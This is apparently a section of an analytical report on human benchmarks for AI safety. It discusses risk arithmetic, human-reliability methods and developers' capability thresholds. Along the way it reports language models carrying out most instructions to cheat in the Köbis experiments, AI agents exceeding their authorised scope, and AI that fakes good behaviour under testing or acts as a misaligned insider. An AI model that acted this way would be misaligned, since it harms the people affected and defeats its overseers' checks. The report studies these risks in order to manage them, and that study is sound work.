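Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared how people and AI models act on others' instructions in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). They ran 13 experiments, most of them using a die-rolling task in which higher reported rolls earn more money. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would see the rolls and report them. Another 975 people acted as agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions. The researchers also gave the instructions to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3.

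People and models nearly always followed instructions to be honest, but they differed when asked to tell the most profitable lie, which was to report a six every time. A further study replaced the die with a tax return, in which the agent declared someone's earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Full cheating meant declaring nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 95% in the die-rolling task and 60% in the tax task. The gap remained when people received instructions written for a machine and machines received instructions written for people, so the phrasing of the instructions doesn't explain it.

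Other experiments in the series tested whether people ask for more cheating when they don't have to spell it out. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine an explicit rule for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. The share fell to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

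These results add to the argument from scale. In the die-rolling study, about 14% of the instructions to the AI asked for full cheating. At that rate, 1,000 delegated tasks would include 140 such requests. Human agents who carried out 40% of them would cheat 56 times, and models that carried out 95% would cheat 133 times. If people delegated ten times as many tasks because the AI was cheap and quick, the models would cheat 1,330 times. Köbis and colleagues also expect more frequent delegation to increase the amount of cheating, even if people are no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person.

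The experiments have clear limits. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes in the die-rolling task were a few cents. The human agents were strangers recruited online who didn't risk displeasing a boss or losing a job, so real employees might obey more often.

A developer can reduce the models' compliance, but in these tests most of the models needed an explicit ban. Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the developer's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. In the die-rolling task, GPT-4 responded well to all three warnings, but the three newer models still usually cheated unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. This is hard to do in practice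 because someone would have to write a ban for each task in advance.

A comparison with humans exposed this problem, which is a point in favor of human benchmarks. But the human result would make a poor target. No bank would buy software that carried out a quarter of the fraudulent orders it received, even if the bank's clerks did the same. A bank tolerates some dishonesty in its staff because it can't hire people who are certain to refuse. It has less reason to tolerate dishonesty in software, which a developer can retrain.

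AI agents also exceeded their authorized scope several times in 2026, and it is hard to find a human rate to compare with these incidents. One candidate is the share of employees who misuse their access to a company's systems each year. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and each employee does 2,000 tasks a year. That is one incident per two million tasks, so a developer whose agents did a billion tasks a year at the same rate would have 500 incidents a year. The human figure would also be doubtful, because companies don't catch everyone and because it partly reflects their controls against deliberate wrongdoing by staff. In addition, many of the agents' incidents happened in kinds of tests that employees never take. It would be more useful for a developer to decide which actions an agent must never take without permission, and treat every breach as a failure.

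### A fixed limit on harm

The best-known alternative to a human benchmark is a maximum rate of harm per hour or per use. Aircraft designers have long aimed to keep each kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft to no more than about one per billion flight hours. This target does not depend on how skilled pilots are.

A footnote in the European Commission's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may choose another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

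At an average speed of 30 mph, the European limit of one death per ten million hours equals one per 300 million miles. Americans have about one road death per 75 million miles, so the limit is about four times as strict as the American average. But a limit per hour is more lenient toward slow vehicles. A robotaxi that averages 15 mph in city traffic covers only 150 million miles in ten million hours, so the limit allows it twice as many deaths per mile.

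Setting a fixed rate doesn't resolve the argument from scale either. Suppose each vehicle operates ten hours a day. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that just met the limit would kill someone about once every three years, and a fleet of a million would kill 365 people a year. To control the total, a regulator would have to tighten the limit as the fleet grew or cap the total directly.

Shared faults can also make a system look as if it meets the limit when it doesn't. A rate as low as one in ten million hours is hard to observe, so guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) lets manufacturers split the limit among parts of the system and test each part separately, provided the parts fail somewhat independently. For example, if a car's cameras and radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both should miss the same pedestrian only once in a million.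 If heavy rain blinds both, the true figure could be much closer to one in 1,000.

Defenders of human benchmarks can fairly reply that fixed limits usually come from human records. The Commission based its figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The JRC acknowledges that the figure doesn't reflect how competent and careful drivers perform, so it is in effect an average-human benchmark written as a number. The aviation target was similarly derived from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. A tenth of those accidents were attributed to aircraft systems, and the resulting rate was divided among an assumed hundred kinds of failure.

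That reply shows where the numbers came from, but a regulator can make a limit stricter as technology improves, even if human drivers get no better. The JRC says that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice, and that manufacturers may take into account the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles.

How strict a fixed limit is also depends on who sets it. The Commission's rules leave the acceptance criteria to each manufacturer, subject to approval. When the rules were still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council objected that public authorities should decide what level of safety is acceptable. That seems right, since a company that chooses its own measure could pick one on which its vehicle does well.

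### As far as reasonably practicable

British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If this standard applied to AI, developers would have to adopt such measures even if their systems were already safer than humans. A robotaxi company whose cars crash 80% less often than human drivers would still have to make a cheap improvement that prevented more crashes.

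Unlike a fixed limit, this standard becomes stricter as use grows. Suppose a software fix costs $5 million and would prevent a tenth of the deaths a fleet causes. In its first year, the fix would cost about $137 million per death prevented in the fleet of 1,000 vehicles above, and about $137,000 in the fleet of a million. The company could reasonably refuse to make the fix for the smaller fleet, but not for the larger one.

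However, the standard has no upper limit on risk. If nobody knows how to make a dangerous system safer at a tolerable cost, the developer has already done everything practicable. Regulators can add a maximum level of risk to prevent this.

The standard also doesn't avoid human comparisons completely. If a fix takes a year to develop and the company has to keep its cars off the road until then, the drawbacks of the fix include the crashes that human drivers have in the meantime. Estimating those crashes requires choosing a human crash rate.

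### Comparison with AI models already in use

A regulator can also compare a new AI model with an older one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes some use of this comparison. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Developers who sign must write down and justify their criteria for judging whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable, and must use that judgment to decide whether to go ahead with the model. The code leaves the criteria largely to the developer, much as the driving rules do.

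The comparison with existing models determines how much checking a new model needs. Developers must normally have independent evaluators assess their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can avoid this by showing, partly through comparable benchmark results, that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers needn't publish summaries of their safety work for models that are similarly safe or safer.

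*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, illustrates the rule with Anthropic's three sizes of model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it has little more to do for the other two, provided it gives them similar protections.

This approach avoids many of the difficulties of human baselines. Both models can take the same test with the same tools and time, and nobody has to recruit experts or decide which of them count. It also reserves effort for the models most likely to be dangerous.

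The main weakness of comparing a small model with a larger one from the same developer is that the two probably share faults. If the evaluators missed a flaw in the larger model, the comparison is unlikely to reveal it in the smaller one. A small, cheap model may also be used far more than a large one, so it could cause more harm in total even if its rate of harm is similar.

The standard could also drift. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last and still count as similar, the tenth successor could be more than two and a half times as risky as the original. Regulators can prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with one that was itself fully evaluated.

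A comparison between models can't show whether the older one was safe enough. Someone must first judge the older model in another way, perhaps against a fixed limit or by asking what people could already do without it.

### Handing safety work to AI

Some authors defend a human comparison even for high-stakes work. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer considers when a company should let AI agents take over the research that keeps its future AI systems safe. He expects the agents eventually to work so quickly that their human supervisors will approve research they can't follow.

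Clymer asks whether handing over to AI agents would be safer than keeping people in charge, since people leak secrets, make mistakes and learn to ignore alarms. He doesn't ask whether it would be safe in an absolute sense, which would be hard to assess because the agents might run into problems that nobody could solve in the time available. He concludes that handing over is safer if the agents are at least as capable as the human experts they replace and behave at least as safely as those experts would until the work is done.

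The condition about behavior is harder to verify, because an AI might behave well only while someone is testing it. Clymer argues that if the agents aren't faking good behavior, they will probably behave in real work much as they did in similar tests. They could start with tasks close to the tests, then develop harder tests as the work became harder. He compares their good behavior to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the center after a small push but falls out after a large one. He doesn't know whether the comparison holds, but says the agents could investigate this as well as the people they replaced could.

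In the comments on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Clymer replied that an AI could learn how careful people improve their views and continue that process for much longer than they could. He agreed that preventing the AI from faking is the main problem that people would still have to solve. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could fail without faking anything, just as a kind and well-behaved musician might do great damage if put in charge of the economy. Clymer answered that developers must separately show that the agents are as skilled as top experts.

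Clymer's comparison is vulnerable to the argument from shared faults. He starts with whole organizations, but to simplify he then compares each AI agent with the person it replaces. Suppose one researcher in a hundred would approve a dangerous system for personal gain, and approval takes three votes out of five. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least three would approve it is about one in 100,000. Suppose five copies of an AI, with the same one-in-a-hundred chance of approving it, then replace the researchers. If one copy would approve it, they all would, so the chance is one in 100. That is about a thousand times higher, even though each agent is as trustworthy as the person it replaced.

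Clymer concedes that AI agents "might be highly correlated" and suggests giving them different goals so that they have reason to report each other. This could help, but a developer would have to test whether the agents' failures were independent. The fair comparison is between a committee of AI agents and a committee of humans.

The argument also assumes that the company has only two options. If people in charge have a 10% chance of a catastrophic mistake and AI agents have an 8% chance, handing control to the agents is safer. But the company could also slow down or stop, and a regulator with an absolute limit of 1% would refuse to let either group continue.

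## How much supervision and safety controls change human error

People rarely kill anyone by accident, considering how many chances they get. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one in 10 billion decisions by American drivers is fatal, based on one road death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. Several commenters objected that drivers' reliability doesn't fully explain this low rate. A driver can usually correct a bad decision with the next one, and engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars that make mistakes less deadly. Better tools, procedures and training made surgery safer in a similar way.

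The human record therefore already includes the effect of many safety controls, and the case for comparing AI systems with supervised experts depends on how large that effect is. In the pharmacy example, a checker cut the expert's errors from 30 to 3 per 10,000 prescriptions. That calculation assumes the checker is no more likely to fail on prescriptions the expert got wrong than on others, which is rarely true of people who work together.

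### Putting numbers on human error

Human reliability analysis is a branch of engineering that estimates how often people will fail at a task. An analyst divides a job into steps, gives each step an error probability, estimates the chance that someone will catch each error in time, and combines the results. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US nuclear regulator. The final version followed in 1983.

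One of their examples is a valve that supplies a reactor's emergency cooling water. Workers test the system every three months, and there is a 0.001 chance that they leave the valve in the wrong position without noticing. If nobody looks at it again until the next test, the water is unavailable 0.1% of the time on average. Adding checks one and two months after the test, each of which misses a wrongly positioned valve 5% of the time, reduces this to about 0.04%. The checks catch nearly every error but remove less than two-thirds of the risk, because the valve can still be in the wrong position for the whole month before the first check.

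Swain and Guttmann also estimated how often a checker fails to notice someone else's error:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a written list or procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without one | 0.20 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check in which the checker takes a measurement | 0.01 |
| Routine check by a second checker | 0.50 |

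These numbers are rough. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects. Their range for the most common kind of check, in the top row, is 0.05 to 0.5.

The pharmacy's checker misses one error in ten, which matches that top row. She may miss a larger share in practice, because the inspectors in those studies caught a smaller share of defects when 1% of items or fewer were defective, and the expert gets only 0.3% of prescriptions wrong.

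### Five levels of dependence

A checker who trusts a colleague expects the work to be right and may overlook an error in plain view. Swain and Guttmann called it "most unusual" for a checker's failures to be completely independent of the worker's. They expected dependence to be higher when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the two people have similar training, status and responsibilities.

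They illustrated dependence with a man checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures again in the same order, he will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Dependence is low if he adds from the bottom up, and roughly zero if he waits a day and starts over. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misunderstand it again the next day. The same check can therefore be good at catching slips but bad at catching errors of judgment.

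THERP reduces all this to five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. In the formulas, N is the chance that the checker would miss an error if dependence were zero. The table applies them to the pharmacy example, in which the expert makes 30 errors per 10,000 prescriptions, the AI working alone makes 10, and N is 0.1.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the expert's error | With N = 0.1 | Errors by the pair per 10,000 | Is the AI alone better? |
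|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 3.0 | No |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 4.4 | No |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 6.9 | No |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 16.5 | Yes |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 30.0 | Yes |

The AI's performance and the expert's stay constant across the rows, but the AI fails the comparison in the first three and passes it in the last two. A vendor and a critic could agree on every measured error rate and still reach opposite conclusions if one assumed high dependence and the other assumed moderate dependence.

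All five formulas are versions of a single one, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write out:

chance of a miss = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0% at the zero level, 5% at low, about 14% at moderate, 50% at high and 100% at complete. In the pharmacy, the AI alone makes as many errors as the two people together when a is about 26%. Above that, the AI is safer.

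The formula also implies that a more skillful checker may add little. At high dependence, even a checker who would catch every error when working independently misses half of the expert's errors. Suppose training lowers N from 0.1 to 0.01. At zero dependence, the pair's errors fall from 3 to 0.3 per 10,000, but at high dependence they fall only from 16.5 to about 15. Reducing the dependence would help much more, for example by having the checker enter each prescription from the original before seeing the expert's entry.

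Dependence also matters if the chain keeps the checker and replaces only the expert, because she may trust the AI more than she trusted her colleague. With high dependence on the AI and low dependence on the expert, she would let through 5.5 of the AI's errors per 10,000 and 4.4 of the expert's. She could also depend less on the AI than on the expert, since it wasn't trained alongside her and may make mistakes that look odd to her.

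Shared equipment can also cause errors to occur together. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician sets up a test instrument and uses it to calibrate three safety devices. If he had a 0.01 chance of getting each device wrong, and the errors were independent, he would get all three wrong once in a million times. But he also has a 0.01 chance of setting up the instrument incorrectly, which would make all three calibrations wrong. Swain and Guttmann judged that he would become suspicious nine times in ten when the second device also seemed to need adjusting. That leaves a 0.001 chance that all three end up wrong, a thousand times the chance if the errors were independent.

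### Where the dependence figures come from

According to Yang and Park, the original percentages had no documented technical basis. The 1983 handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence using data from student operators who ran a simplified reactor simulator. They counted how often a student who failed at one action also failed at a later one. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Two were below the pharmacy's break-even point of 26%, and six were above it.

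This is weak evidence about the pharmacy. Each estimate comes from only one or two students who failed at both actions, out of 12 to 16 trials. The examples include no pairs of actions where no student failed at both, and such pairs would have given estimates of zero. The study also concerns successive actions by one person, whereas a separate checker has at least a chance to see the work afresh. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary. They found that dependence was lower when the two actions involved different parts of the control display. If this finding holds up, it would support giving a checker a separate view of the work.

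Swain and Guttmann describe an older experiment that is closer to checking. Experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two, for a total of 75%. Three independent inspections that each caught 45% of the remaining defects would have found 83%. In the second inspection, the inspectors missed about 40 of every 55 remaining defects, which implies a dependence of about 39%.

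Some of those defects were presumably hard to see. Two inspectors who had never met would both tend to miss them, so separating a checker from the worker can't remove all dependence. The inspectors also knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expected routine checks in a power plant to be less effective, so they advised analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers.

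In a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst first looks for specific connections that could make two failures related, then decides whether the failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For the cases in between, the analyst can make a quick, rough estimate or work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task. This method makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but someone still has to judge how strong each connection is. Yang and Park say the field still generally relies on the THERP equations.

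### Medicines, operations and cockpits

Research on whether double-checking medicines reduces errors is inconclusive. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues in BMJ Quality & Safety found thirteen studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses carried out the checks. None of the thirteen measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Still, hospitals would hardly need a careful study to notice if a second nurse caught nine in ten medication errors.

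A later study by Westbrook and colleagues suggests why the benefit is hard to find. Observers followed nurses at a children's hospital that required two nurses to check many drugs. In nearly all of those checks, the nurses worked together or one told the other what to expect. In THERP's terms, their checks were highly dependent. Where hospital policy required a double check, the researchers found no association between double-checking and fewer errors. The study doesn't show that independent checks fail, because the observers saw so few of them.

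Early results for surgical checklists were much more promising. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on eight hospitals around the world that had introduced a 19-item checklist, with items such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. But the study had no comparison group, and hospital staff knew that researchers were collecting data, so the checklist may not have caused all of the improvement.

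Ontario then told its hospitals to use surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues compared outcomes for more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The result rules out an improvement like the one in 2009, when deaths nearly halved. A smaller benefit is still possible, since the result is compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more.

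The 2009 study of eight hospitals shows what may be possible when a motivated team introduces a checklist with support. The Ontario study shows what happened when a whole health system adopted one, so figures like Ontario's are the right ones for comparing a surgical AI with supervised surgeons as they now work. The 2009 figures would be a reasonable standard only if hospitals could reproduce the conditions behind them.

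The European Union Aviation Safety Agency studied a proposal to let one pilot fly during the cruise while the other rests. It concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this was as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included fatigue, the loss of cross-checking, and what would happen if the only pilot on duty fell ill.

The agency didn't measure how many more accidents a lone pilot would have, so its conclusion gives no error rate to use in a comparison. It does show that the checking formula is incomplete, because the formula covers the errors a second pilot catches but not that pilot's share of the workload or ability to land the plane if the first pilot collapses. An AI that was excellent at spotting pilots' mistakes could replace the checking without replacing the other two contributions.

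### Human drivers in newer cars

Safety controls can also be devices, such as the systems in many new cars that warn the driver of a likely collision or brake automatically. A person driving a new car may therefore be a harder standard for an automated vehicle to meet than a person driving an average car.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with both. Waymo (2024) announced the results in December of that year. The study covered 25.3 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars. It used liability insurance claims as a stand-in for crashes that a driver had caused, and drew its human figures from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the two sets of reductions:

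| Waymo compared with | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | −88% | −92% |
| Latest-generation human-driven cars | −86% | −90% |

The table also allows an estimate of how much safer the newer cars were. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 8% of the rate for all cars and 10% of the rate for newer ones. Because Waymo's own rate is the same in both comparisons, it cancels out:

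newer cars' rate ÷ all cars' rate = 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8

So people in newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims and about 14% fewer property-damage claims per mile than people in general. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figures could be from 11% to 29% for injuries and from 7% to 21% for damage.

The technology may not explain all of this, since people who buy new cars may drive differently from people who keep old ones. Even if it did, the choice between these two benchmarks would make little difference for Waymo. It would matter a great deal for a weaker system. A system with 10% fewer injury claims than the average driver would be worse than a typical driver in a new car.

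### Checks that become routine approval

Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a part, then read the meter on the wrench over the worker's shoulder as he tightened it. Instead, the worker called over a friend, who asked him what the torque should be. The worker tightened the part while looking back at his friend rather than at the meter, until the friend said it was fine. An analyst who assumed this check caught nine errors in ten would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

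Swain and Guttmann saw similar shortcuts elsewhere. Workers carried out several steps and then ticked them all off at once. At one plant, management threatened to dock the pay of anyone who didn't follow the written procedures, but the technicians' manuals often lay open at the wrong page. The problem shrank only after someone rewrote the procedures with fewer unnecessary words. Another plant had an excellent system of numbered tags to show which valves were out of their normal position. When the person in charge of the tags was busy, he sometimes removed them and left the valves for someone else to reset.

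One estimate is that workers misuse a checklist half the time, meaning that they don't finish and tick off one step before starting the next. Some reviewers thought the true rate was higher. If the same is true in operating theaters, a hospital could report that its surgeons always complete the checklist and still get little benefit from it.

The dependence formula also applies to a checker who approves some work without looking. If she approves a share a of the work this way and checks the rest properly, the chance that she misses an error is a + (1 − a) × N. A pharmacy checker who approves half the prescriptions without looking is therefore as likely to miss an error as one with high dependence. The break-even point is about a quarter of the prescriptions. If she approves more than that without looking, the AI working alone makes fewer errors than she and the expert do together.

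Swain and Guttmann dismissed the worry that workers become careless when they know someone will check their work. They argued that the check would do net harm only if the worker's extra errors outnumbered the errors the checker caught, and they knew of no such case. If the checker catches nine errors in ten, the worker would have to make more than ten times as many errors for the check to do net harm. But the argument is reassuring only where the check works well. At high dependence between worker and checker, the checker catches only 45% of errors, so the check would do net harm if the worker's error rate rose by a little over 80%.

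A workplace can avoid much of this guesswork by measuring how often its checks miss errors. Suppose the pharmacy chain asks an independent team to review old prescriptions, and the team finds 200 that the expert got wrong. If the checker missed 60 of them, or 30%, the pair makes about 9 errors per 10,000, slightly fewer than the AI. The 30% already includes misses caused by misplaced trust, hard cases and skipped checks, so the chain doesn't have to estimate each separately. The chain needs the independent team because its own records contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

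The audit should be unannounced and cover ordinary days. A checker who knows that researchers are watching will probably stop approving work without properly checking it, so the result would reflect an expert who is better supervised than usual.

### Deliberate wrongdoing

Error probabilities hold only if nobody is trying to get past the check. An employee who wants to steal secrets or sabotage a system can wait for the night shift, choose the least attentive checker or forge the paperwork. Organizations use other controls against such employees, including background checks, monitoring and rules that require two people to act together.

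Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that the US government should adapt these controls to AI models with access to sensitive systems. The government already vets staff before and after it gives them classified access, and monitors their activity on classified networks. For AI, they propose tests that try to provoke a model into misusing its access, continuous monitoring, and controls that would prevent harm if the tests and monitoring both failed.

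Safety controls on people have had serious failures. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign power, and Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, had access to the identities of covert agents. Some insiders hid their actions for decades. Terry Childs, a network engineer, refused to give up control of part of San Francisco's computer network.

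Such cases show that vetted people sometimes do great harm, but they don't show how well vetting works. An agency that employs two spies may have turned away eight others or none, and the number it later caught would be the same either way. An agency can't easily test this, because it would have to hire people without vetting them. Pistillo and colleagues call the existing measures well established, but give no figures for how much those measures reduce wrongdoing.

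Two-person rules seem far stronger on paper than in practice. If one employee in 1,000 would sabotage a system and the rule pairs people at random, both members of a pair would be saboteurs one time in a million. But a saboteur may recruit a partner, or fool one who doesn't understand what they are approving. If that works 1% of the time, the dependence formula gives about a one in 90,000 chance that sabotage gets past both people, eleven times the chance under random pairing. Even slight dependence between the two people multiplies the risk more when wrongdoing is rarer.

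Airlines have tried requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane into the Alps, killing everyone on board. Europe's aviation safety agency then recommended the two-person rule, under which a flight attendant would step in when a pilot left. The following year, it let airlines decide whether to keep the rule after assessing their own risks. A second person might stop a suicidal pilot, but the rule also gives many more people access to the controls.

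We can't tell from experience which effect is larger. A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* cited Wikipedia's count of eight pilot suicides on commercial flights in fifty years, out of roughly a billion flights. Commenters disagreed about whether such deaths belong in the human error rate. One argued that they do, because the passengers die either way. Another replied that intentional killing is more like an AI pursuing the wrong goal than like an AI making a mistake.

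An assessor can count accidental errors and deliberate harm separately. For accidental errors, there is usually some human record to compare with, even if the effect of supervision and other checks is uncertain. Nobody has a reliable rate of deliberate harm by vetted and monitored staff, so a developer who claims that an AI agent is as trustworthy as such staff has no number to support the comparison. The developer can still compare the controls. If a bank requires two employees to approve a large transfer, an AI agent that can make the same transfer alone has fewer checks on it than a person would, whatever its error rate.

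## Human comparators in dangerous-capability thresholds

Matching a careful driver is a reason to release an AI system, but matching a professional hacker is a reason to add safeguards. Choosing a more skilled human for the comparison is therefore more cautious for driving but less cautious for hacking, where it delays the safeguards.

A *release threshold* is the level of safety a system must show before anyone may use it. If a regulator sets this threshold at a human's reliability, choosing a more reliable human makes the test harder to pass. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a system. A developer who sets this threshold at the ability of a more able human adds safeguards later.

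Suppose a developer's models start at zero on a test and gain 20 points a year. The test might measure a useful skill, such as repairing software, or a dangerous one, such as breaking into it.

| Human comparator | Score | AI matches it after | If a match permits release | If a match triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 20 | 1 year | Least cautious | Most cautious |
| Professional | 50 | 2.5 years | In between | In between |
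| World-class team | 80 | 4 years | Most cautious | Least cautious |

A developer who chose the world-class team for the dangerous test would add no safeguards until three years after the models had overtaken amateurs.

The conditions under which people take the test matter in the same way. Rested experts with good software set a high baseline. That makes the test stricter if a system must match humans to be released, but more lenient if it must stay below them on a dangerous ability. Using the best human attempt as the baseline makes a dangerous-ability test more lenient still. A developer who wants to release a system quickly therefore has an incentive to use weak humans in the first kind of test and strong humans in the second. "Below expert level" in a safety document can be a warning or a reassurance, depending on what the test measured.

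The most cautious comparator isn't always the best one, because safeguards have drawbacks. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some questions from biology students. If a system needed this filter as soon as it matched an untrained person, developers would have to add it to systems that are no more dangerous than a textbook.

### The person helped and the person replaced

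Capability thresholds for weapons usually involve two people, the one the AI helps and the specialist whose knowledge it replaces. An AI reaches the threshold sooner if the chosen specialist is less skilled, but it can reach the threshold later if the person it helps is less skilled.

Suppose a weapon takes 100 units of know-how to make, and a trained biologist has 90 units while a novice has 20. The biologist could make it with an AI that supplies 10 units, but the novice would need one that supplies 80. AI would therefore reach a threshold based on helping biologists before one based on helping novices. Novices still matter because there are so many of them. If there are 1,000 such biologists and 100,000 such novices, helping the novices would add a hundred times as many people who could make the weapon as helping the biologists.

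Developers deal with this partly by setting one threshold for helping novices make known weapons and another for helping experts make new, more dangerous ones. An AI that could help trained biologists make a known weapon, but couldn't yet help novices do so, might cross neither threshold.

### Whom the developers name

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and the more serious "Critical". Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI was still using it in September.

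| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| New weapons of this kind | "A well-resourced team" that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | "An expert" | No separate level |
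| Cyberattacks | No threshold | No attacker named | No attacker named |
| AI research | "Our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | High: a "mid-career research engineer" as an assistant; Critical: a "superhuman" research scientist | "Any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" |

Google DeepMind's entry for ordinary weapons describes actors by their resources instead of their training, although it looks like the others. It could cover a biologist with a small budget, who might fall into the gap between novices and experts. Google DeepMind also has a lower level for the same actors when the likely harm is significant but not severe.

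For new weapons, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. To reach the threshold, the AI must replace a kind of specialist that may number only in the hundreds worldwide. Such a strong comparator would, on its own, trigger safeguards late. Anthropic partly compensates for this by keeping its protections against ordinary weapons in place, and it plans to extend them to more uses at the higher threshold.

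The developers also make different assumptions about which tools people would have without the AI. OpenAI assumes unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's example for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google DeepMind imagines one without generative AI. A fixed date keeps the baseline from drifting, as it can when developers compare each new model with the last. But it makes the comparison harder to test as time passes, because researchers can't easily give volunteers the internet of 2021.

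Google DeepMind may take present-day tools into account after a model has reached a threshold, by considering whether other public models are equally capable and less protected. If they are, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

### Cyberattacks without a named attacker

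OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what the model can do. The High level includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The Critical level includes developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach Critical.

Defining a threshold by whether an AI system can breach hardened targets avoids having to decide whether to compare it with a teenager or an intelligence agency. The definition still depends partly on humans, because engineers harden systems against human attackers, and a "hardened" target is roughly one that most of those attackers fail to breach. An evaluator still has to decide how hard the targets should be. A test on systems that only a national agency could penetrate would trigger safeguards later than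 a test on an ordinary company's network.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model gives enough additional help with serious attacks to cause severe harm. This is more relevant than whether the model matches a hacker's skill, but an evaluator must estimate who would use the help and how often they would succeed, which requires assumptions about attackers that the threshold doesn't specify.

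### Comparing AI with a company's own researchers

AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers pose a different kind of danger, because they may speed up progress so much that safeguards can't keep up. The obvious comparators are the developer's own researchers.

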